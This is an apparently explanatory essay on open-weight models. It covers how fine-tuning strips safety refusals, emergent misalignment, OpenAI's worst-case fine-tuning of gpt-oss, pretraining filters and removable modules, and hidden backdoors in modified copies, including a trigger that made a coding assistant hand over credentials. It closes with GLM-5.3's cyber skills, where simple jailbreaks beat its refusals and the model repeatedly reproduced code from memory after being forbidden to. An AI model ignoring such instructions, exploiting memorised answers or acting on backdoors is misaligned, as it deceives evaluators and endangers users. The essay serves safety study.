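Businesses have adopted open models more slowly than the scores suggest. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports Mozilla's finding that 73% of large enterprises had adopted closed AI and 57% open models. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use hundreds of models, eight of the ten most used models by tokens in August 2026 were open-weight. But the latest revenue figures, from the Linux Foundation, show that closed providers took 96% of model revenue there between May and September 2025. Developers who use a marketplace are also more likely than most companies to shop around for a cheap model.

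Z.ai's business is the clearest case of paid adoption, although the evidence is second-hand. Lambert writes that the company reportedly reached $1 billion in annual recurring revenue, largely by installing models on customers' own premises. He also says that AI researchers he knows kept using GLM-5.2 for weeks after its release, some of them on their own clusters, because it was fast and easy to use. Lambert has a stake in open models, and his acquaintances are better equipped than most users. But OpenAI and Anthropic can't install their models on customers' premises without handing over the weights, so on-premises installation is a plausible reason to pay Z.ai.

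The developers of these models are too large to count as the small teams in the access argument. GLM-5 has well over a hundred listed contributors. Mint's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026) cites Bloomberg's reports that Moonshot raised money at a valuation of about $50 billion and passed $1 billion in recurring revenue in August. Blaze Media's opinion article *Open-source AI is pitched as freedom. What's really in the box?* (2026) puts recent fundraising at about $2 billion for Moonshot and reportedly over $7 billion for DeepSeek.

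Z.ai and Moonshot are small only beside the leaders. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's recurring revenue above $65 billion, about 65 times that of either company. It is remarkable that a company of Z.ai's size can stay within a few months of Anthropic, and this supports a claim about competition between large firms. The team that spent $600 on Alpaca has benefited differently, because it can now start from GLM-5.3 instead of LLaMA. It will keep benefiting as long as companies like Z.ai and Moonshot find it good business to give away their best models. Z.ai already has shareholders to convince of this, and Moonshot may soon as well, since Bloomberg reports that it could list in Hong Kong in early 2027.

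## What fine-tuning does to safety training, from Llama 2 to gpt-oss

A finished model comes with both its abilities and the refusals its developer trained into it. A team that fine-tunes the model for its own purposes usually wants to keep those refusals. But fine-tuning changes the parameters they depend on, and the refusals are often lost.

### Harm that nobody intends

In 2023 researchers from Princeton, Stanford, Virginia Tech and IBM tested how fine-tuning affects safety training in Meta's open-weight Llama-2-Chat and in GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's service. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (Henderson, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a policy brief for Stanford, summarises the results. In one set of experiments, models fine-tuned on harmless datasets that researchers commonly use to improve capabilities answered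 significantly more harmful requests than the originals had. Safety declined less than it did with data chosen to weaken it, although the brief gives no percentages. Deliberately removing the refusals was also cheap for both models.

Henderson and colleagues give the example of a company that customises a model for a school app without realising that this removes some of its safety measures. The company may have chosen the model because the original passed its safety tests, but those results no longer apply to the customised version. The brief recommends that providers warn customers about this and give them the means to repeat the safety training afterwards. Most developers kept the material needed for that training private, even when they released the model.

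The brief also concludes that a closed model is about as risky as an open one if customers can fine-tune it. That was a fair reading of the 2023 results, but the provider of a closed model can inspect the training data, add safety examples to every customer's run and filter the finished model's answers. Nobody can impose these measures on a downloaded copy of an open model. Henderson and colleagues grant that closed models may prove easier to protect in these ways, though customers would lose some privacy.

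### Why harmless data weakens refusals

Fine-tuning makes models forget, as the research on LoRA showed, and refusing may simply be one of the things they forget. Work from 2026 tries to explain why it goes so easily. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on 5,000 examples from Dolly, a public set of ordinary instructions with answers. At each training step t, they measured how far the parameters θ had moved from their starting values in a "danger" direction:

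p(t) = (θ_t − θ_0) · V

V is a vector of length 1 that points from the original model towards a version that had learned to give harmful answers. The team also built a safety direction from a version with extra safety training. To check both, they moved the model's parameters along each direction. The model became steadily less safe along V and safer along the safety direction.

As the model trained on Dolly, its parameters drifted steadily in the danger direction and hardly moved in the safety direction. Its safety score, which came from a reward model, fell only from about 5 to 4 as p rose from 0 to 6, then dropped below 1 even though the drift had slowed. Wang and colleagues take this as support for an earlier idea that a safe model sits in a kind of basin, where its parameters can move some distance with little effect before its safety collapses. If that is right, a team that checks for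 safety after a short trial run could find almost nothing wrong, and the model could still lose most of its refusals in the full run.

The team reports the same pattern with other models and datasets, but part of the pattern may come from how they built the two directions. The danger version was trained on example answers, as the Dolly model was, while the safety version was trained with DPO. Two models trained by the same method may well move in similar directions for reasons that have little to do with safety.

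Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, approach the question through the mathematics of a training step. Each step raises the probability of the words in the data and lowers the probability of other words that the model currently favours, by more for the words it favours most. Let a be the chance that the model gives an aligned answer, such as a refusal when someone makes a harmful request. In the simplest version of the theory, one step changes a by an amount proportional to

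a(1 − a) [D − a·c₁ + (1 − a)·c₂]

D is the pull of the new data, which is positive if the data resembles aligned answers and negative if it resembles other answers. c₁ measures how narrow the aligned answers are by summing the squared probabilities of their possible next words. It equals 1 if the next word is always the same and gets smaller as the next word varies. c₂ is the same measure for the other answers.

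Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and the new data resembles neither its refusals nor its other answers, so D is zero. The other answers open with ten equally likely words, so c₂ is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. If every refusal opens with the same word, c₁ is 1 and the bracket is −0.89. If the refusals open equally often with five different words, c₁ is 0.2 and the bracket is −0.17. The model whose refusals all open with the same word therefore starts to lose them about five times as fast, even though the new data contains nothing against refusing. Huang and colleagues varied the diversity of the training data in experiments and saw changes consistent with this. The simple version overstates the speed because it assumes that what a model learns from one prompt carries over fully to every other prompt. The full theory weights the effect by how similar the prompts are.

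The theory also predicts that a model which has lost its alignment will relearn it faster than it first learned it, and the experiments support this. That makes it more practical to repeat safety training after customising a model, as the Stanford brief recommended.

A team might instead try to leave out the examples that do the damage. Ordinary content filters don't help, because the examples contain nothing offensive. Earlier research that Wang and colleagues review suggests that the damage depends partly on how similar the new data is to the data used for alignment. *Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* (2026) describes a method that compares a customer's examples with a small trusted set and a known harmful set, then keeps those closer to the trusted set and further from the harmful one. The paper reports a considerable gain in safety with little loss of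 performance on the customer's task.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues found a stranger effect, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned models to answer ordinary programming requests with code that contained hidden security flaws, and the models also began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Some were racist or sexist, and some suggested self-harm. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues report in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2026) that the original effect was strongest in large models such as GPT-4o and much weaker in Qwen2.5 models of 7 and 32 billion parameters. Later studies produced it consistently in models as small as half a billion parameters.

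Kaczér and colleagues measured the effect in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. They trained adapters on four datasets of about 5,400 examples each, one of insecure code and three of subtly bad advice on law, medicine and security. They then asked each fine-tuned model eight open-ended questions in three formats and had GPT-4o mini score the answers. They counted an answer as misaligned if it made sense but scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment.

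Before fine-tuning, 0.08% of the answers were misaligned. The share rose to 4% after training on insecure code, and much higher after training on bad advice: 20% for medical, 25% for legal and 26% for security. Training on *secure* code also raised it to 1.3%, a third of the rate for insecure code, so fine-tuning on any code, secure or not, may explain some of the insecure-code result. Each figure comes from a single run, and a second run might change the smaller ones considerably.

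Forgetting could explain part of this, since harmless data produces a weaker version of the effect. But forgetting how to refuse wouldn't obviously lead a model to offer bad advice. Soligo and colleagues, cited by Kaczér and colleagues, found that making a model harmful in general takes a smaller change to its parameters than making it harmful in only one subject. Other researchers traced the effect in GPT-4o to a few internal features that resemble a "bad persona". On this account, the model comes to give bad medical answers by adopting a persona that would give them.

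The results show that testing a fine-tuned model only on its intended task can miss a serious problem. They don't measure how much damage a few errors in a hospital's or law firm's records would do, because the bad datasets consisted entirely of harmful answers.

Kaczér and colleagues also tested defences that a provider or a careful team could apply during training. One penalises drift from the original model, using the same KL term as RLHF. Another penalises changes in the model's internal activity. A third adds an "evil" pattern to that activity, so that the parameters don't need to shift in that direction to fit the bad examples, and removes the pattern after training. A fourth, inoculation prompting, tells the model during training that it is a malicious assistant, so that it associates the bad behaviour with the instruction. The last mixes in ordinary helpful examples (5% extra in these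 tests), chosen either at random or because a misaligned model predicts them much less well than an aligned one does.

The first two columns below are averages across the four bad datasets. The third shows accuracy at arithmetic with the symbols' meanings swapped, a harmless task that requires new behaviour. The last shows accuracy at school mathematics after reinforcement learning, for a smaller Qwen model that started at 66.3%.

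| Defence | Misaligned answers (%) | Incoherent answers (%) | Swapped arithmetic (%) | Mathematics after reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 18.1 | 37.7 | 90.7 |
| Penalty on drift (KL) | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 87.7 |
| Penalty on internal changes | 18.8 | 17.8 | 37.7 | not tested |
| "Evil" pattern during training | 0.8 | 4.1 | 39.2 | 38.3 |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5 | 14.0 | 38.4 | 91.0 |
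| Extra examples, random | 2.2 | 18.5 | 38.2 | 91.3 |
| Extra examples, selected | 1.0 | 13.4 | 38.5 | not tested |

The drift penalty prevented nearly all the misalignment, but it also stopped the model from learning the swapped arithmetic. It didn't impede learning on a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese, so the arithmetic may be an unusually severe test. The "evil" pattern gave the lowest rate of misaligned answers but ruined the reinforcement learning. Selected extra examples were the best compromise. They add little work, since they increase the training data by only 5% and the candidates need to be scored only once. However, about one answer in eight was incoherent with this method, compared with one in a hundred for the original model.

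A small team with a downloaded model could use the same defence if it knew about the problem. The experiments used open models of modest size, partly to keep the work cheap and repeatable.

### What OpenAI could make of gpt-oss

Refusals are weak evidence that an open-weight model is safe to release, because users can train them away. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers therefore tried to find out how dangerous somebody else could make them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the attempt, which focused on the larger model, gpt-oss-120b. The researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good data and at least a million dollars' worth of GPU time, who could train the model much further but couldn't build one like it from scratch. They made a version that hardly ever refused,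 with no loss of ability, and then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. For this they used OpenAI's own system for training reasoning models, which few attackers could match.

OpenAI rates a model's biological capability as "High" if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The closed comparison model was a version of o3 without refusals, which OpenAI had judged to be below that level. The open-weight comparison models were DeepSeek's R1 (the May 2025 update), Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

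In biology, the modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the rest. It answered written questions very well but was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that skill. On four other tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than R1 with a web browser. Overall it was somewhat ahead of the other open-weight models, though on most tests one of them already scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss. It also did worse than o3 in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the modified model did not reach High in either field.

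Wallace and colleagues judged gpt-oss by its marginal risk, the harm that a release adds to what people could already do. They estimated that it adds a small amount in biology. They did not give the rival open-weight models the same extra training, so they underestimate what an attacker could do with those models. This makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it should, which if anything strengthens the case for releasing it. The study also doesn't show how dangerous a modified R1 or Kimi K2 could be.

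Using o3 as a reference point is more debatable. OpenAI had already treated a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, so a result near o3 was less reassuring than it might seem. The tests were also proxies for real harm, and OpenAI had an interest in the outcome. Still, few developers have examined a modified version of their own model this thoroughly before release, and testing only whether the original model refused harmful requests would have revealed much less.

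A decision based on marginal risk also goes out of date. Once gpt-oss was public, it became part of the baseline for judging the next release, and a series of small increases in risk can add up to a large one. The study's reassuring findings about gpt-oss don't extend to the much stronger open-weight models of 2026, such as GLM-5.2.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of pretraining

OpenAI had also removed some hazardous biological text from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount drawn from several biology-related datasets. To test the effect of the halving, the researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained on the full amount. With refusals removed from both, the two models did about equally well on the biology tests. Halving the data had no visible effect, perhaps because half of a very large collection still contains most of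 the relevant information.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) argues for a more thorough version of the same idea, filtering the pretraining data to build tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models. Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the model and trains it not to share that knowledge, so an attacker only has to undo the refusal training. If the model never saw the knowledge, the attacker has to collect suitable texts and train the model on them, which takes more data, computation and expertise. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports that the filtered models resisted attempts to recover the missing ability by fine-tuning, though an attacker with much more data or computation should expect to recover part of it.

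Filtering leaves a gap because a language model can also use information in its prompt. A user who already has a dangerous document can paste it in, or the model can find one with a search tool. A model that reads and reasons well can then explain and apply the text, even if it saw nothing similar in pretraining. Wallace and colleagues report from earlier work at OpenAI that web browsing substantially improves a model's results on tests of biological risk. Filtering therefore protects best when users wouldn't know what to look for, or when the knowledge is hard to find in writing.

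Filtering training data is also hard to do well. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Data Filtering* that identifying harmful text across trillions of words is expensive. Larger models also learn more from each example, so even a small amount of mislabelled dangerous text could be enough to teach them harmful knowledge.

### Making a model hard to retrain

Tamper-resistant training tries to make a model difficult to adapt to harmful uses even though it already has the relevant knowledge. *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (Chan, Bucknall and colleagues, 2023) describes an early demonstration from that year, the "self-destructing model". Its developers tried to make fine-tuning the model for one designated harmful task as hard as training a new model from random parameters. If that worked for a large model, an attacker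 would lose the benefit of its pretraining.

But the developer has to choose the task in advance, and an attacker can choose another or train for longer than the developer tested. Peter Henderson, who led the work on self-destructing models, also led the Stanford brief, which says that no existing defence was foolproof and more advanced attacks could overcome many of them.

Unlearning, which is meant to delete knowledge from a finished model, has a similar weakness. Roland and colleagues tested one such method and found that a little further training reversed most of its effect. The model still contained the knowledge it had appeared to lose.

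Roland and colleagues (mostly at the company AE Studio, with two at Anthropic) propose separating the knowledge during pretraining. They add small extra modules to each layer, one for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology text, for example, the virology module always learns from it, while the general parameters learn from it only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment). Most of the specialised knowledge therefore ends up in the module, which the developer can delete before release. With four modules, one training run gives 2⁴ = 16 possible versions of the model, whereas filtering would need 16 runs.

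The main experiment trained a model of 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for specialised code. The team measured how much an altered model still knew about a subject by comparing it with an ordinary model at different points in training. A score of 0.6 means that the altered model predicts text on the subject as well as the ordinary one did after 60% of its training. The score doesn't fall to zero for a deleted subject, because general knowledge of English and science also helps to predict a paper on virology.

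Deleting a module removed its subject about as well as filtering did and left general performance nearly unchanged. Deletion had a clear advantage when the team labelled only half of the training data, with an average score on the deleted subjects of 0.60, against 0.85 for filtering. This is probably because once a module has specialised in virology, unlabelled text on virology also mostly changes that module. If this holds at scale, it would partly address the worry about mislabelled text.

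The deleted knowledge was also hard to restore, although the test was small. The team retrained the models on about half a million tokens from each subject, a twentieth of the size of Alpaca's dataset. The method worked about as well as filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and removal became more effective as the models grew. Pretraining a model on filtered data and then training a separate LoRA adapter on each sensitive subject was simpler and worked almost as well. A company could publish the base model and reserve the adapters for approved customers.

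Nobody has tried either arrangement on a model close to the size of GLM-5.3, which has 753 billion parameters. Roland and colleagues measured how well the models predict text but not what they could do, and they don't know whether ordinary post-training would weaken the separation. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls the results preliminary and says the company has not used the method in any Claude model and may never use it. It adds that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them. Cybersecurity looks especially hard to separate, because a model that writes and repairs software well already knows much of what an attacker needs.

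These methods also move the work of making an open model safe to pretraining, the most expensive stage of its development. Refusals come from post-training, which is cheap to repeat and therefore cheap to reverse. Filtering and removable modules last longer because the developer has to put them in during pretraining. If the developer leaves them out, a small team that downloads the model can't add them.

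### Easier fine-tuning and scattered responsibility

Chan and colleagues argued in 2023 that cheaper fine-tuning of downloadable models increases hazard, by which they mean how severe and common the sources of harm are. They cite QLoRA, LoRA and Alpaca among the advances that reduced the cost.

The first part of the argument concerns small groups that want to carry out an attack. Cheaper fine-tuning wouldn't change their motives, but it would lower their costs, because a suitably trained model could help fill gaps in their knowledge. More of them should then find an attempt worthwhile. Defenders get cheaper models too, but Chan and colleagues doubt that this compensates. Governments already have the money to build models, and are usually held back by a lack of evidence about who was responsible or of jurisdiction over the culprits. Chan and colleagues accept that cybersecurity may be different,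 since defenders could use cheap models to find and fix flaws before anyone exploits them.

Chan and colleagues argue that releasing a model's weights gives up time that society could use to prepare for dangerous abilities, even if falling training costs would eventually spread those abilities anyway. In their example, if GPT-4 cost $100 million to train and the price halved every nine months, it would take about twelve years to fall to $1,000.

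The weakest step is the assumption that attackers can find data from which a model would learn something new and dangerous, which the paper describes as very uncertain. In the gpt-oss study, OpenAI's researchers had expert data and far more money than a small group would have, but they still couldn't bring the model up to expert level at debugging protocols. This suggests that the step is hard, at least in biology. Cheap fine-tuning seems much better at unlocking abilities a model already has than at adding new ones. If so, the risk grows mainly when somebody releases a stronger model, and less when fine-tuning gets cheaper.

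The second part of the argument is about oversight. Strangers can pool their computers to train a model together, or merge models they fine-tuned separately, so no single participant pays much. Chan and colleagues expect this to produce more models that need testing for dangerous abilities. Proper testing takes time and outside experts, and is hard to require of a loose group whose members may be anonymous. Chan and colleagues leave open who would be liable for harm done by such a model. Large collaborative projects of this kind have not been prominent among the cases here, but the number of modified models has grown, and each may behave differently from the version its original developer tested.

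Chan and colleagues acknowledge substantial benefits. Academics and independent researchers need to fine-tune models to study them, including for safety, as in the work on emergent misalignment. Volunteers can adapt a model to a minority language that no large company would serve. Wide access could also keep a few corporations and governments from deciding alone how everyone uses AI. Chan and colleagues ask for defences that survive fine-tuning, and don't conclude that developers should stop releasing weights. OpenAI, AE Studio and the others were still looking for such defences in 2025 and 2026.

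### Copies with hidden backdoors

A user can also be the victim of someone else's fine-tuning. Most people can't run a model such as GLM-5.3 at full size, so they look for a version that someone else, possibly a stranger, has compressed or adapted. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* reports joint guidance from Microsoft and Nvidia, which warns that compressing, merging or fine-tuning a model can weaken its protections while its performance on ordinary tasks stays the same. A user who sees the model performing normally would have little reason to suspect that its protections are weaker.

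A malicious modifier could also add a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only when the model meets a particular trigger. The security company ProjectDiscovery built one into a small Qwen model to show it was possible. When the model came across the trigger while working as a coding assistant, it handed over the project's credentials. Its researchers concluded that if a company were using such a model, "almost nothing you run today would notice". In a separate controlled experiment, Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a lasting backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters. Both findings come from organisations with a commercial interest in security, and neither shows how often criminals do this.

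Testing is a poor defence, because the model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger that the tester doesn't know. Microsoft and Nvidia therefore advise companies to check where a model came from before testing its behaviour. If the developer has signed the files cryptographically, a company can confirm that its copy matches the original. If the files are unsigned, the company should record their integrity as an open risk.

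However, a signature can't show that the original was clean. Security researchers at F5 Labs point out that most developers don't disclose their training data, so outsiders can't tell what was trained into a model or why. Even a harmless compressed copy will fail the comparison with the original, because compression changes the files. The safest course is to download the signed original and compress it oneself, which takes some skill and, for the largest models, more than a terabyte of storage.

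## Attackers and defenders with the same open model: the cyber skills of GLM-5.3

OpenAI released gpt-oss after its researchers trained a copy to be as dangerous as they could make it and found that it still fell short of the company's threshold. A year later, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which in one test attacked browser software about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had thought too risky for general release. Both criminals and the people who defend networks can download GLM-5.3. Whether the release does more harm than good depends on what each side could already do and how much the model adds.

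### The marginal-risk framework

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed a way of working this out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They argue that it isn't enough to show that somebody could do harm with an open model, because the same person might have done it with a search engine, ordinary software or a closed model. An assessment should go through six steps:

1. Identify the threat, meaning who would do what to whom.
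2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist already.
4. Gather evidence of how much risk the open model adds.
5. Work out how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Suppose criminals would break into 100 companies in a year without a new model. If only the criminals had the model, they would break into 130, but the companies' defenders use it too and stop 20 of those attacks. The marginal harm is then 10 break-ins.

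In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to automated searches for software flaws. They judged the marginal risk to be low because security tools could already find many flaws and defenders could use the new models too. The steps still apply to GLM-5.3, but the judgement doesn't, because the models of that time could do little on their own.

The main worry with GLM-5.3 is a person or gang that wants to break into computers but can't write an exploit, a program that uses a software flaw to take control of a machine. Such people can already turn to black markets for malware, for exploits of undiscovered flaws and for access to victims' networks, as Saxe describes in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*. Skilled people also need a model less than the headlines suggest. According to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), researchers could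 already find, without such a model, many of the bugs that Mythos was finding.

### A two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company wanted two weeks to test and strengthen its controls because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. In the meantime, only selected security partners could use it, in controlled environments. The title of Z.ai's announcement called the cyber capabilities "emergent", which suggests that they exceeded the company's expectations. Z.ai had, however, deliberately trained the model on cyber tasks during post-training.

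Baptista and Chen, who reported on the launch, list several protections: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work, and training it to refuse malicious tasks. Only the refusal training stays with the weights when somebody downloads them. Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control how people would use or modify the model after publication, and it published the weights after the two weeks.

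Z.ai presented the release as a benefit to defenders. It said that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, including some in the Linux kernel. It also offered to scan the code of open-source projects. These are the company's own counts, and raw counts of this kind need checking. The company Noze gives an example in its post on *GLM-5.3*. The developers of CyberGym, one of the tests Z.ai used, ran models against current software and got 759 crashes, which manual checking reduced to nine confirmed, previously unknown flaws. In open-source projects, volunteers often have to do this checking.

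GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, higher than Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. CyberGym mostly tests whether a model can reproduce flaws that people have already found and described, so a high score is weaker evidence that it can discover new ones.

### What outsiders found

CAISI, the American government's testing centre for AI, published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September and called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date. CAISI put the model about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

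Anthropic followed on 29 September with *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which compares the model with Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had announced in April and offered only to trusted defenders. The comparison included ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56.

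These are success rates of 12.2% and 13.7%. If the attempts were independent, each figure would have a margin of error of about three points, so the difference could be due to chance. But the 410 attempts were probably not independent, because each model presumably tried each of the 41 flaws ten times. A model that succeeds in 12% of attempts may succeed often on a few easy flaws and never on the rest, in which case an attacker would gain nothing by retrying the hard ones.

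In a second test, private to Anthropic, models had to gain full control of a program in each of 100 randomly chosen tasks. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% and GLM-5.2 in none. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded in 6%, and Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in none. With so few successes, this test can't distinguish 4% from 6% either, but it suggests that GLM-5.3 can sometimes take full control of a program, which earlier open models could hardly do at all.

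Anthropic's researchers also worked with the model and found previously unknown flaws in a browser and in device software. In another trial, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash built a working attack from flaws that were already public. This took eight hours of model time, 20 minutes of a person's time and $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. These results are weaker evidence of what someone who can't write an exploit could do with the models, because the people in these sessions were security researchers who knew what to ask for and could recognise a promising lead.

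Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's refusals in 64 to 100% of simulated tests but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards in place. Anyone with GLM-5.3's weights could also remove most of its refusals for a few thousand dollars.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these claims. It competes with Z.ai, sells the kind of restricted access that an open release undercuts, and was considering a stock market listing when it published the post. CAISI's separate finding makes the claim about capability hard to dismiss, although CAISI belongs to a government that sees China as its main rival in AI. The comparison of safeguards is more questionable, because Anthropic chose the techniques and was testing its own products. Still, few would dispute the direction of the result, since a downloaded copy runs without its developer's filters.

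A month later the security company Irregular published tests of longer attacks, in which a model must choose a route through a simulated network and recover when something fails. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 refused none of the 13 scenarios and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. The leading closed models did far better. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, and Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* mentions another result of 12 out of 12. The sets of scenarios weren't identical, but the gap between 3 of 13 and 9 of 10 is too large for that alone to explain.

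Irregular also asked the model to find flaws that the testers had planted in open-source code. In about 80% of the successful runs it examined, code that GLM-5.3 had reconstructed from memory contributed to the result. A model that remembers the original code can notice what the testers changed, but this doesn't help it find a real flaw that has always been there. Irregular had also seen closed models do this, so tests with planted flaws probably overstate the skills of open and closed models alike. When the testers explicitly forbade GLM-5.3 to reproduce code from memory, it repeatedly did so anyway. This matters especially to defenders, because a company that lets the model work on the company's own network relies on it to follow instructions.

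### Kimi K3 and the limits of general scores

Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 had the same score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in August. Their results as attackers were very different.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI tested K3 together in July, shortly before Moonshot published the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 took control of the target in none of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so in an average of 20. With partial credit for the earlier stages of an attack, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

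The institutes also used The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The attack route through it has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. K3 completed the whole route in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models managed six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if somebody directs it and gives it a way in. Real networks should be harder to attack, because the simulation has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers deliberately included a route through it.

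K3's failure on all 41 tasks, taken with Anthropic's private test, suggests that it was weaker than GLM-5.3 at writing complete exploits, despite having nearly four times as many parameters. The failures don't prove that K3 can't write one, because a model that succeeded 7% of the time would still fail all 41 tasks about one time in 20. Z.ai's cyber practice tasks are a likely reason for GLM-5.3's advantage. A general index is therefore a poor guide to how much an open model adds to attackers' abilities, and a developer can change that amount in two months of post-training.

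### How far behind closed models in cyber

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* is the most detailed published measurement of the cyber lag. AISI ran two kinds of test on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the two leading open-weight models before K3.

The first kind was a set of 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding flaws. Of these, 18 needed only a technical background, 25 suited an apprentice, 19 suited a practitioner with three to ten years' experience, and 8 suited an expert. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The second kind was the simulated networks, including The Last Ones, where each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. AISI then looked for the closed model with similar results and counted the months between the two models' release dates.

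In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) had reached the same figure that AISI got from its short tasks. It found the model's cyber skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. Epoch AI has since combined several cyber tests into an index, and Barry places GLM-5.3 on it in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. An earlier study by Lyptus Research, which The Decoder describes, used 291 tasks and measured how long each would take a human.

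| Evaluator | Open-weight model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 |
| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 |
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | just under 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.3 | about 4 |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| Lyptus Research | open models generally | 5.7 |

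AISI's headline estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag leaves out V4-Pro's worst result. On The Last Ones, a simulated network, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't led in cyber even when it was new. V4-Pro's lag on that test was therefore more than seven months. AISI gives the simulated networks less weight because it has fewer of them, and because a model can stall there through poor planning as well as poor hacking.

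The most puzzling difference in the table is between CAISI's estimate of a four-month lag and Epoch's estimate of six to seven months for the same model. This may be partly because closed models improve in jumps. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August. If the model's score matches that of Mythos Preview, from April, it is a little over four months behind. If its score is slightly lower, the nearest earlier match may be a model from February, which makes the lag more than six months. A small difference in the choice of tests could therefore change which lag an evaluator reports.

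Test results also depend on the computing budget. Lyptus found that with two million tokens, GPT-5.3 Codex could handle tasks that take humans 3.1 hours, and with ten million, tasks that take 10.5 hours. A low limit may therefore hide most of the difference between a model that makes good use of a long attempt and one that doesn't. Results can also depend on the host, because some companies run open models badly for their customers. *How far behind are open models* gives this as a reason why private tests might exaggerate the gap between open and closed models. It found that the gap was almost twice as large on private benchmarks, which developers can't prepare for, as on public ones.

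Evaluators disagree on whether open models lag more or less in cyber than they do overall. CAISI put GLM-5.2 six months behind overall but only four in cyber. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* also gives V4-Pro a longer overall lag than its five months on AISI's short tasks. Epoch AI found the opposite, with an average lag of four months overall and six to seven in cyber. "About half a year" is a reasonable single estimate, but the table doesn't establish whether the lag shrank or grew between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.

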